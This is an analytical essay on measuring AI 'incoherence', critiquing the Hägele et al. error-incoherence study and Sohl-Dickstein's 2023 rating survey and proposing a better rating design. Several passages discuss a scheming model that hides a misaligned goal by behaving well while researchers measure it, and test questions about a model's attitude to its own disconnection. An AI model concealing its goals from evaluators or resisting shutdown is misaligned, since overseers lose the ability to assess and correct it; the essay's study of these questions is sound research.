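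Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the model fixed. On the multiple-choice tests, they vary the worked examples in the prompt and the random sampling of the model's output, using ten sets of examples and three attempts per set. This leaves out the differences between training runs, which Sohl-Dickstein had suggested measuring. Those differences can be large. In earlier work that Hägele and colleagues cite, models with identical accuracy disagreed on 70% of individual predictions.

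### An example in which error falls and error-incoherence rises

Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, and four models always answer B when they are wrong. Each model answers the question 30 times.

| Model | Correct attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Small | 6 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
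| Large | 24 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Nearly perfect | 29 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.97 |

The small model's average answer is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, while the correct answer is 1 for A and 0 for B, so its squared bias is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The squared distance from its average answer is 1.28 for each of its six correct attempts and 0.08 for each of its 24 wrong ones. The mean of these squared distances is its variance, 0.32. The large model has the same variance but much less bias, so its total error is a quarter as large and its error-incoherence is four times as high.

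In this simple case, error-incoherence equals the share of correct attempts, so it adds no information beyond the model's accuracy. It becomes more informative with several questions. Suppose one model always gets the first of two questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the second, while another model gets each question right half the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%. The first has an error-incoherence of 0 because its errors are always the same, and the second has 0.5 because it is inconsistent on both questions.

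Hägele and colleagues published their code and data, so anyone with access to the models can repeat the measurement. They found that test-wide averages stabilise at around 30 attempts per question, although the values for single questions may not. Their method is a big improvement on using six raters who may each have understood coherence differently.

The result still depends on how people run the model. If they turn sampling off and fix the prompt, for example, the variance should be zero, so all the model's errors count as coherent. Averaging several attempts also changes the result, by the same arithmetic as averaging raters. Averaging eight attempts by the large model in the table reduces the variance from 0.32 to 0.04 and leaves the squared bias at 0.08, so error-incoherence drops from 0.80 to 0.33. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with OpenAI's o4-mini. An AI agent often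 can't average its attempts, because it can't undo what it has already done.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (real software problems) and questions about a model's attitude to matters such as its own survival. They grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions on all of these tests. They call this their most robust finding.

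A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* considered this result trivially obvious. The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on complex tasks, but that there is no reason for consistent misalignment to increase with complexity, so variance must account for a growing share of the error. But the commenter counted every mistake as variance, whereas a model that has learned the wrong formula makes the same mistake every time, which counts as bias.

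The result also doesn't follow just because random errors accumulate, which Hägele and colleagues mention as a reason to expect incoherence over long sequences. Suppose each step adds a constant error of 0.1 and an independent random error with a variance of 1. After one step, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 1, so error-incoherence is 0.99. After 100 steps, the constant errors add up to 10, so the squared bias is 100. The variance is also 100, so error-incoherence has fallen to 0.5. The opposite trend in the experiments is therefore an empirical finding about these models and tasks.

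The cause of the trend is less clear. Models reason for longer about questions that are harder for them, and their accuracy fell as reasoning length increased. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

Another critic pointed out that the questions could produce this difference. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support almost any of them. Long attempts would then scatter more whichever model wrote them. The comparison of long and short attempts can't rule this out. The cause might also run the other way, since wavering between two answers may make a model write more.

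An experiment with reasoning budgets comes closer to testing cause and effect. When the researchers used the providers' settings to let models reason for longer, performance improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget helps a model detect and correct its mistakes. Although errors are more incoherent when a model happens to reason for a long time, there is little sign that the extra reasoning causes this.

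### Model size

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although they describe the rise as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions.

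The researchers also trained very small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But the researchers turned sampling off and started each model from 4,096 different points, so the variance in this experiment measures differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts at one task.

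*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the smallest models ended up in the wrong place because they lacked ability, not because they tended to pursue another goal. In the formula, "bias" covers any consistent shortfall, so a model that consistently can't do something could have the same bias as one that consistently refuses to do it. Only the model that refuses resembles the misaligned AI in the argument about catastrophe.

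The critique also argues that the paper emphasises its results selectively. The abstract says that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most of the experiments coherence stayed about the same or increased with size. Even for Gemma 3, which the critique counts as an exception, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

One of the paper's authors replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three panels in the main figure on scale show a robust rise. One of those panels shows the 2023 survey, and without it the figure shows a clear rise in tiny models trained for a single task and a mixed result in language models. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits the experiments better than the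 abstract does.

### What the raters ranked and what the experiments measured

Error-incoherence describes only an entity's failures, whereas the 2023 raters considered everything it does. The nearly perfect model in the example answers correctly 29 times out of 30, which most people would call consistent, yet its error-incoherence is 0.97. A more extreme example in the critique has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so at least 99.9% of the model's error comes from variance. The critique's objection is that it is unclear why this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue a harmful goal.

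One author replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal the model pursued would not be consistent between copies or over time. That is sensible as a point about the composition of the errors, but much of the reassurance in this example comes from the tiny total error, which the ratio leaves out. A model with a thousand times as much of both kinds of error would have the same error-incoherence but be far less reliable.

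At the other extreme, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. The author accepted this, but he considers the measure undefined for the critique's rock until someone specifies an objective to compare the rock with. Some of the 2023 raters might have agreed that the broken model is coherent, because a single utility function can easily describe its behaviour. Others might have ranked it low because it doesn't seem to be trying to do anything.

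The measure can also miss self-undermining behaviour completely. If a programming agent writes a correct function and then deletes it in exactly the same way on all 30 attempts, a rater who watched a single attempt could reasonably call the agent a hot mess. But the code fails the same tests every time, so the error is all bias and error-incoherence is 0.

Some variation is deliberate. A commenter on the critique noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors soon starts to lose, so a good player varies their moves. Comparing each move with a fixed target would make the better player seem less coherent. This would matter in negotiation, creative writing or any other task where predictability is a weakness, but it doesn't affect multiple-choice tests with one correct answer.

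A model that hides a misaligned goal is the most important case for AI safety, and the critic objects that the paper assumes away this possibility. One co-author disagreed, because such a model would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want, so its failures would count as bias. This is true once the model acts on its goal. But as the critic replied in the comments, a scheming model can look friendly and incoherent while researchers are measuring it. If it does its best on the test, they see only its ordinary mistakes, which may well be mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that needing well-defined targets limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

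Error-incoherence comes closest to the raters' question when the test is about a model's own goals. The researchers asked Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, and it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. Still, a rater who saw those answers would have good reason to doubt that the model had a consistent goal about its own survival, at least one that its answers reveal.

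Consistency between attempts is therefore part of what a rater could mean by a "self-consistent set of goals". It doesn't cover whether the parts of an entity work together within one attempt, or whether its successful behaviour serves a single purpose.

### The narrower name

A commenter on the critique compared the paper to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity*, in which a researcher invents a technical quantity, names it after a familiar feature of human minds, and then publishes the results as discoveries about that feature. Even if the experiments are flawless, the conclusion requires evidence that the quantity resembles the feature.

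In reply to the critique, one of the paper's authors suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He also listed two other kinds of coherence that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single transcript are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but the conference abstract by Hägele and colleagues still uses "incoherence". *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability*, a proposal for evaluating AI systems over long tasks, attributes much of the dispute to one word having several meanings and adopts the suggestion to use a narrower label.

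The new name makes the definition clearer, but the paper doesn't use it everywhere. According to one heading, models become "more incoherent" the longer they reason. "Error-incoherence" also contains the old word, so readers could easily assume that the experiments and the survey measured the same property.

### Comparing the measure with ratings

Researchers could test that assumption by asking people to rate the coherence of models whose error-incoherence has been measured. Hägele and colleagues did not do this, and the 2023 survey can't supply the ratings because it took place before any of the language models they tested were released.

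Comparing error-incoherence and rated incoherence directly is a better test of whether they agree than showing that both rise with intelligence. If each had a correlation of 0.6 with intelligence, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. For example, large models might have varied errors because they have already eliminated most of their systematic ones, while raters might call the same models incoherent because they can do so many unrelated things.

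A direct comparison would have to allow for disagreement among the raters. If their average rating had a reliability of 0.6, its correlation with even a perfect measure of the same property would be only about √0.6, or 0.77. A moderate correlation would therefore be encouraging, and a weak one could result from problems with either the ratings or the measure. It would help if the raters read the same 30 attempts used in the calculation, because they would then have the same evidence about what each model did. Any large disagreement that remained would probably be about the meaning of "coherent".

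## The checks a rating study needs before it can support a claim

Ratings are still needed when behaviour can be measured, because only ratings can show whether a quantity such as error-incoherence matches what people mean by coherence. But the ratings have to be better than those in the 2023 survey. Fairly easy checks would catch most of that survey's problems. The order of the checks matters because a badly worded question can't be fixed after people have answered it.

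### The question and the rubric

The first check is that each question asks about one property, unlike the three-part coherence question in the 2023 survey. If all three phrasings are of interest, a separate group of raters should answer each one.

Raters can still interpret a single phrase such as "self-undermining" in different ways, so they also need a rubric with examples of each level. Without the examples, one rater may choose "often" where another chooses "sometimes" for the same behavior.

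The choice of examples can also bias the result. If the incoherent examples are all clever people and the coherent ones are all insects, raters will learn the hot mess theory from the rubric before they start. Each level therefore needs both simple and complex examples. The examples of severe self-undermining could be a faulty thermostat that runs the heating and cooling at once and a government whose ministries cancel each other's policies. No example should be an entity that the raters will judge.

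Rubrics can work for quite abstract properties. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) contains 18 rubrics for the demands a test question makes on whoever answers it, such as logical reasoning, critical thinking or social understanding. Each rubric defines one demand and describes six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for social understanding and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

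Five of the researchers tested the rubrics on 900 questions, 50 per scale. Three of the five rated each question independently. They then discussed every question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority vote.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called $r_{WG}$. It compares the variance of the raters' scores for one question, $s^2$, with the variance that would result if raters picked levels at random:

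$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{random}}}$$

With six equally likely levels, the random variance is 35/12, or about 2.92. Ratings of 2, 2 and 3 from three raters give an $r_{WG}$ of 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.66.

| Comparison | Lowest scale | Highest scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters before the meeting | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human consensus and GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
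| Human consensus and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Human consensus and Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

(One passage of the 2025 preprint calls the GPT-4o figures Spearman correlations, but its methods section and the *Nature* supplement both give them as $r_{WG}$.)

These are good results, but they measure agreement rather than reliability. An average $r_{WG}$ of 0.83 means the raters' scores for the same question had a variance of about 0.5. If the true levels were spread evenly from 0 to 5, the single-rater reliability would be about 0.85. If the true levels had a variance of only 0.5, the reliability would be 0.5 with the same $r_{WG}$. The researchers made sure that at least three questions came from each level, which helps, but they could also have reported an intraclass correlation.

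The raters had also helped write the paper, so they knew the rubrics' purpose better than outside raters would. No group rated the same questions without a rubric, so we can't tell how much of the agreement the rubrics produced.

The levels give raters a standard outside their own opinions. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale means about a tenth as many people could answer the question, so roughly one person in a thousand could answer a question at level 4. Nobody has proposed a similar standard for how coherent a charity is.

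### Permission not to answer, and a pilot

Raters should be able to answer "cannot judge". The 2023 survey had no such option, so nobody can separate the opinions in its data from the guesses.

Forcing raters to give a definite answer can hide how uncertain they are. In another part of the work by Zhou and colleagues, a researcher reviewed 50 cases in which GPT-4o had marked the answer key to a test question as surely wrong. The researcher agreed with 32% of these verdicts, disagreed with 6% and was uncertain about 62%. If the only options had been "agree" and "disagree", the researcher would have had to guess on that 62%, and a reader could have mistaken the guesses for a finding about GPT-4o's accuracy.

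The option to decline a judgment needs a precise meaning, which the OECD's "Maybe" lacked in 2016. Researchers should also report how often raters declined to judge each entity. If everyone skips the difficult entities, agreement on the rest will be higher than it would have been on the full list.

A pilot with a few raters who won't take part in the main study shows whether people understand the question as the researcher does. The raters' reasons are more informative than their agreement, so the researcher can ask each rater to restate the question and explain a few difficult answers. Ten minutes of conversation would probably have revealed the rule of thumb that led one of Sohl-Dickstein's raters to put every organisation above every human.

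### The number of raters

The pilot's ratings also help a researcher decide how many raters to recruit. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides this into two stages. The researcher first estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as entities, raters and wordings, and then calculates how reliable the averages would be for different numbers of raters and wordings. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula for AI models that answer several test items and receive scores from several raters. The same reasoning works for entities that people rate under several wordings of a question. If each rater sees one wording, the reliability of the averages is

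$$G = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{EW}^2}{n_W} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ER}^2}{n_R}}$$

Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance between entities, $n_W$ is the number of wordings and $n_R$ is the total number of raters. $\sigma_{EW}^2$ measures how much changing the wording shifts entities relative to each other, and $\sigma_{ER}^2$ covers the remaining differences between raters, including error. The formula leaves out a rater's general strictness, which doesn't affect the order of the entities.

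In the simplest case, the wording makes no difference and the middle term is zero. The formula then reduces to Spearman–Brown, and the number of raters needed to reach a reliability of $G$ from a single-rater reliability of $\rho$ is

$$n_R = \frac{G}{1-G}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

For a $\rho$ of 0.2 and a target of 0.8, this is 4 × 4, or 16 raters.

| Single-rater reliability | Raters for 0.67 | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
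|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A small pilot estimates $\rho$ very imprecisely. Suppose five people rate 20 entities and the estimate is 0.2. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.45, so the study might need anywhere from 5 raters to more than 100. With 60 entities, the interval narrows to about 0.10 to 0.33, and the study might need between 9 and 37 raters. A cautious researcher would plan for a value near the bottom of the interval or recruit in stages.

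The wording term matters when the wording affects the ratings. Suppose the entity variance is 1, the wording variance is 0.5 and the rater variance is 3.5. One rater using a randomly chosen wording still has a reliability of 1/5, or 0.2.

| Raters in total | One wording | Two wordings | Four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 480 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

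Sixteen raters spread across four wordings do better than 480 raters who all see the same wording. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes more generally that researchers should spend their budget on reducing the largest source of error.

A study that uses only one wording of its question cannot separate the effect of the wording from real differences between entities, so with 16 raters it would report a reliability of 0.87 instead of 0.58. The higher figure is correct for that exact question, but a claim about coherence must also hold when the question is reasonably paraphrased.

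The calculation assumes that the wordings paraphrase one definition. Averaging ratings of "pursues a single goal" with ratings of "does not undermine itself" would produce a stable score that mixes two properties. The researcher was asking one question at a time to avoid that mixture.

### Hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance

Before the main study, researchers should also write down their predictions, how they will analyse the answers and which results would count against those predictions. Otherwise they can choose, perhaps without noticing, whichever analysis gives the clearest pattern. Sohl-Dickstein recommended this kind of preregistration for any follow-up to his survey.

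He had already done it in part for the fictional characters, but the post doesn't give a level of disagreement at which he would discard a set of rankings. Setting a limit beforehand would have made it easier to defend leaving out the fictional characters while keeping the coherence rankings.

Most papers take their cutoffs for acceptable reliability from earlier work. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling kappa values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and above that almost perfect. They acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8 but accepts values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. For $r_{WG}$, the customary minimum is 0.7.

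Nothing in the mathematics changes at these cutoffs. Whether ratings pass a cutoff also depends on the coefficient, the distance it uses and how varied the entities are. Landis and Koch's labels are particularly misleading for average ratings, because the reliability of the average becomes "almost perfect" on almost any question if enough people answer it.

It is more useful to ask how often a given reliability would lead to a mistake. If the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the probability that the average ratings put two random entities in the wrong order is

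$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \frac12 - \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{G}}{\pi}$$

| Reliability of the averages | Pairs in the wrong order | Out of the 1,770 pairs among 60 entities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 624 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 386 |
| 0.67 | 20% | 347 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 261 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 181 |

Even at Krippendorff's stricter limit of 0.8, about one pair of entities in seven is ranked in the wrong order. This is acceptable for studying the overall trend among 60 entities, because that reliability weakens a correlation by only about a tenth. It is not good enough to support the claim that one particular AI model is more coherent than another, unless their scores are far apart. The threshold should therefore depend on the claim, and may differ between claims in the same study.

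### Checks during rating

Researchers should assign the wordings to raters at random. If raters could choose, those who preferred one wording might differ from the rest in other ways. With random assignment, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

Each rater should also answer some questions twice. If every rater has a settled opinion about which of two entities is more coherent, and gives it 90% of the time, then two answers from the same person will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and so will answers from two people with the same settled opinion. If people match their own earlier answers 82% of the time but match each other only 60% of the time, carelessness cannot explain the difference. In this example, two raters would have the same settled opinion about only 66% of the comparisons.

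Unless raters answer the same question more than once, a researcher can't distinguish a rater's unusual but stable view from a slip. Similarly, Stanford AIMS Lab points out that when an AI model attempts each question only once, nobody can tell a particular strength on that question from a lucky guess.

Raters who repeat a comparison may remember their first answer, so the repeats should come much later, ideally with the two entities in reverse order. Reversing the order also exposes raters who tend to pick whichever entity comes first. A stable difference between raters can come from different knowledge of the entities as well as different understandings of the construct. Asking raters how well they know each entity helps to separate these two causes.

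Sohl-Dickstein suggested replacing the tedious sorting of 60 entities with paired comparisons, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Each person can then answer as many as they like and stay within their area of expertise. The rubric's examples become sample comparisons, each with a short explanation of the answer.

A sorted list also hides contradictions, because it always has a consistent order. Paired comparisons can reveal that someone ranks a crow above a company, the company above a chatbot and the chatbot above the crow. A person who answered at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples. A rater who produces cycles nearly that often either can't judge the entities or keeps changing criteria.

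A researcher can convert the comparisons into Elo scores, the system that chess federations use to rate players. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of two entities, the expected share of raters who choose A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

Sohl-Dickstein liked this property because it gives the numbers a meaning that average ranks lack. For example, a gap of 70 points means that 60% of raters choose A. But that 60% could come from raters who all lean slightly towards A, or from a split between 60% who are certain of A and 40% who are certain of B. The score is the same in both cases, so the study still needs the repeated questions and the individual answers to distinguish them.

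### Checks after rating

A rating study should first report a coefficient of agreement and its confidence interval for each construct. The interval matters as much as the estimate. If the preregistered minimum is 0.6 and the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.8, the study has not shown that its average ratings are reliable enough.

The next check is for groups of raters who agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. Clustering software will divide almost any set of raters in two, so the researcher should compare the result with artificial data in which all raters share the same opinion and differ only by random error. If the clusters match the wordings that raters received, the wording explains the split. Otherwise, the written explanations from the pilot may suggest a cause.

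Small panels can miss a group of raters. If 20% of people understand the question in an unusual way, six randomly chosen raters will include none of them 26% of the time. With 16 raters, the risk falls to 3%.

Researchers should then recompute the main result for every rater and every wording. When each rater has judged only some of the pairs, they can simply count how often that rater called the less intelligent entity more coherent. For someone who answered 100 comparisons at random, the count would usually fall between 40 and 60. If nearly everyone is above 60, the trend doesn't depend on who took part. If half the raters are at 75 and the other half at 35, the average is 55 even though the two halves show opposite trends.

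A study can pass all of these checks even if its raters were judging a different property, such as simplicity or predictability. To catch this, other groups of raters should rate the same entities on those properties. Suppose rated coherence correlates at 0.8 with rated simplicity, and the average ratings of each have a reliability of 0.8. Corrected for attenuation, the correlation is 0.8/√(0.8 × 0.8) = 1, so the ratings give no evidence that the two groups were judging different properties.

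Zhou and colleagues regard two of their 18 scales as redundant only if no question could score high on one and low on the other, and they argue that even a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for such questions. This definition is sensible, but finding a few such questions in the data is not enough to establish that the scales differ, because some of the scores could be rating errors. A safer method is to search deliberately for clear examples and check that independent raters recognise them.

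Another common approach is to calculate what remains of the main correlation after allowing for the related property. With $r_{CI}$ for the correlation between coherence and intelligence, and $S$ for simplicity, the partial correlation is

$$r_{CI\cdot S} = \frac{r_{CI}-r_{CS}\,r_{IS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CS}^2)(1-r_{IS}^2)}}$$

If coherence correlates at −0.6 with intelligence and 0.8 with simplicity, and intelligence correlates at −0.7 with simplicity, then controlling for simplicity shrinks the correlation between coherence and intelligence from −0.6 to −0.09.

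A supporter of the hot mess theory could fairly object that removing the effect of simplicity also removes the mechanism Sohl-Dickstein proposed, which is that complexity makes intelligent systems less coherent. To help separate coherence from simplicity, the list of entities should include complicated ones with one clear goal, such as a strong chess program, and simple ones that defeat themselves, such as ants that walk in a circle. If raters call the chess program coherent and the ants incoherent, they are judging more than simplicity.

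### Agreement that comes from training

A critic could object that these checks reward agreement, which researchers can produce by training raters to use an arbitrary rule. Suppose a rubric gives an organisation a higher coherence score the fewer different goals its mission statement lists. Raters would agree almost perfectly, but a dishonest organisation with a short statement would get an excellent score.

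Some evidence supports this worry. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the general difficulty of each test question, once with a rubric and once by just asking how difficult it was on a scale from 1 to 5. They then checked how well each rating predicted which questions 15 language models would answer correctly. They measured the probability that the predictions ranked a question a model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance. On questions similar to those used to fit the predictions, the average was 0.704 with the rubric and 0.729 without it. Ratings made without the rubric also predicted better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

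The comparison shows that a more detailed definition can make a rating less useful. It isn't quite fair to rubrics in general, because the simple question prompted GPT-4o for its own impression of difficulty, whereas the rubric was meant to measure difficulty independently of the model.

The same supplement contains the best reply to the objection. Together, the ratings on the 18 specific scales and how easy the answer was to guess raised the figure to 0.838. That test doesn't depend on any rater's opinion of the scales, since a model either answers a question correctly or doesn't. Ratings of coherence need a similar test against something the raters haven't seen. For example, if people rate how consistent an AI model's goals are from one set of conversations, their ratings should predict how often the model contradicts itself in another.

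Researchers can also reduce the risk during training. They should publish the ratings made before any discussion, as Zhou and colleagues did, because later agreement may only mean that the group deferred to someone. They can train a second group using only the written rubric, to test whether raters can apply the definition without the trainer's explanations. They can also have another group rate the entities without a rubric. If this group ranks the entities very differently from the raters who used the rubric, the rubric has probably changed which construct is being rated.

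### Questions with several valid answers

Another objection is that disagreement isn't always a fault. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating indeterminacy, where one rater considers more than one answer reasonable. This differs from disagreement between raters who are each sure of a different answer.

Most questionnaires force raters to pick one answer, which hides whether they disagree or find more than one answer reasonable. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say a company is coherent and 40 say it isn't. All 100 might have firm opinions. Or 20 might be sure that it is coherent while the other 80 find both answers defensible and toss a coin. The expected result is 60 to 40 in either case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the sets of answers people found reasonable from their forced choices,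 unless the options already include every possible combination of answers.

One recommendation is to include a clearly defined "Maybe" in yes-or-no questions and a "Tie" in comparisons. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every answer they consider reasonable. When a study has already collected forced choices, a smaller sample in which people give both a forced choice and every answer they consider reasonable can help correct them. In experiments, 100 items rated both ways worked almost as well as complete data.

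The experiments covered 11 rating tasks, including the coherence of text, and eight language models as judges. In a task about toxic comments, the usual comparison using forced choices ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. When the researchers compared sets of reasonable answers instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with human decisions. Elangovan and colleagues' measure of the distance between distributions has the same problem because it also relies on forced choices.

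The human raters in these experiments had to choose a single answer, so Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions about how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The ranking with Mistral Small on top is correct only under some of those assumptions. Their theorem doesn't depend on these assumptions, and neither does the finding that the language models differed a lot in how they resolved cases where both answers were acceptable.

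For a vague construct, it seems right to record several valid answers, and this could raise the measured agreement. In the example with 80 undecided people, two random raters give the same answer 52% of the time when they must pick one, but mark the same set of reasonable answers 68% of the time.

Averaging the ratings does not support a claim that depends on undecided comparisons. If most raters think that either a crow or a sea anemone could count as more coherent, the concept doesn't determine their order, even if the average ranks one higher. To check whether a claim depends on such cases, a researcher can recompute the result twice, first resolving all the undecided comparisons in favour of the hypothesis and then all of them against it. If the trend holds both times, it has strong support. If the second calculation reverses it, the conclusion depends on how raters happened to choose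 between answers they considered equally good.

### The 2023 survey redesigned

Sohl-Dickstein listed many of the changes his survey needed, including more precise definitions, a broader group of raters, more entities from more people, paired comparisons and preregistration. His best idea was to give different raters different definitions of coherence, because even a wording everyone agrees on would not show how the trend depends on the definition. The table combines his proposals with the other checks.

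| Part of the study | 2023 survey | Redesign | Proposed by Sohl-Dickstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of coherence | Three phrasings in one question | Three definitions, each for a separate group | Yes |
| Wording | One | Two paraphrases of each definition, assigned at random | No |
| Rubric | None | Worked examples at every level, both simple and complex | No |
| Entities | 60, chosen for varied intelligence | 180, also chosen for varied coherence | Partly |
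| Raters | 11 from one peer group | 288 from several backgrounds | Partly |
| Task | Sort the whole list | Compare pairs | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Guess | "Cannot judge" and "either answer is reasonable" | No |
| Repeats | None | 20 comparisons per rater | No |
| Other properties | None | Simplicity and predictability | No |
| Analysis plan | Fictional characters only | Hypotheses, tests and thresholds | Yes |

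The study would have six groups of 48 raters, one each for intelligence, simplicity, predictability and the three definitions of coherence. Each rater would answer 100 different comparisons and then repeat 20 of them, which would take an hour at 30 seconds per comparison. Longer sessions would be risky, since raters in the task-demand study needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 questions and blamed tiredness for some of their inconsistent answers.

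The 180 entities would be 60 living creatures, 60 organisations and 60 AI models. Raters would compare entities only within these categories, where the 2023 trends were easier to interpret. With 4,800 comparisons per group, each entity would appear in about 53 of them.

Including more entities matters as much as recruiting more raters. If a category has only 15 entities and the correlation within it is −0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to −0.13, however many people rate them. With 60 entities, it narrows to between −0.74 and −0.41.

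The number of raters needed is more of a guess. The figure of 16 raters for a single-rater reliability of 0.2 assumes that everyone rates every entity, but here each person sees only a fraction of the pairs. Three times as many raters, or 48, seems a reasonable starting point, and a simulation based on the pilot could improve that estimate.

Raters would also receive a short factual description of each entity, so they don't have to guess what a foreign charity does. The descriptions should be about the same length, and their writers shouldn't know the hypothesis. Otherwise the more intelligent entities might get longer and messier descriptions, and raters could end up judging the writing instead of the entities.

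Before collecting any answers, the researchers would publish what each outcome means. For example:

- If the trend is downward for all three definitions and for at least 80% of the coherence raters, people with quite different ideas of coherence really do see more intelligent entities as less coherent.
- If it is downward only for "pursues a single goal", the survey shows that intelligent entities seem to want more things, but not that they get in their own way.
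- If raters of coherence and simplicity produce nearly the same order, even for the chess program and the circling ants, the study has no separate measure of coherence.
- If the lower end of the confidence interval for a definition's reliability is below 0.6, the researchers publish the individual answers for that definition but draw no trend from the averages.

Sohl-Dickstein also suggested asking about other attributes, including how much damage an entity can do. A seventh group could rate this, which would take another 48 hours of work. Its answers would be as subjective as the rest, but they would show whether people who consider an entity incoherent also consider it less dangerous, as the argument from the original survey assumed.
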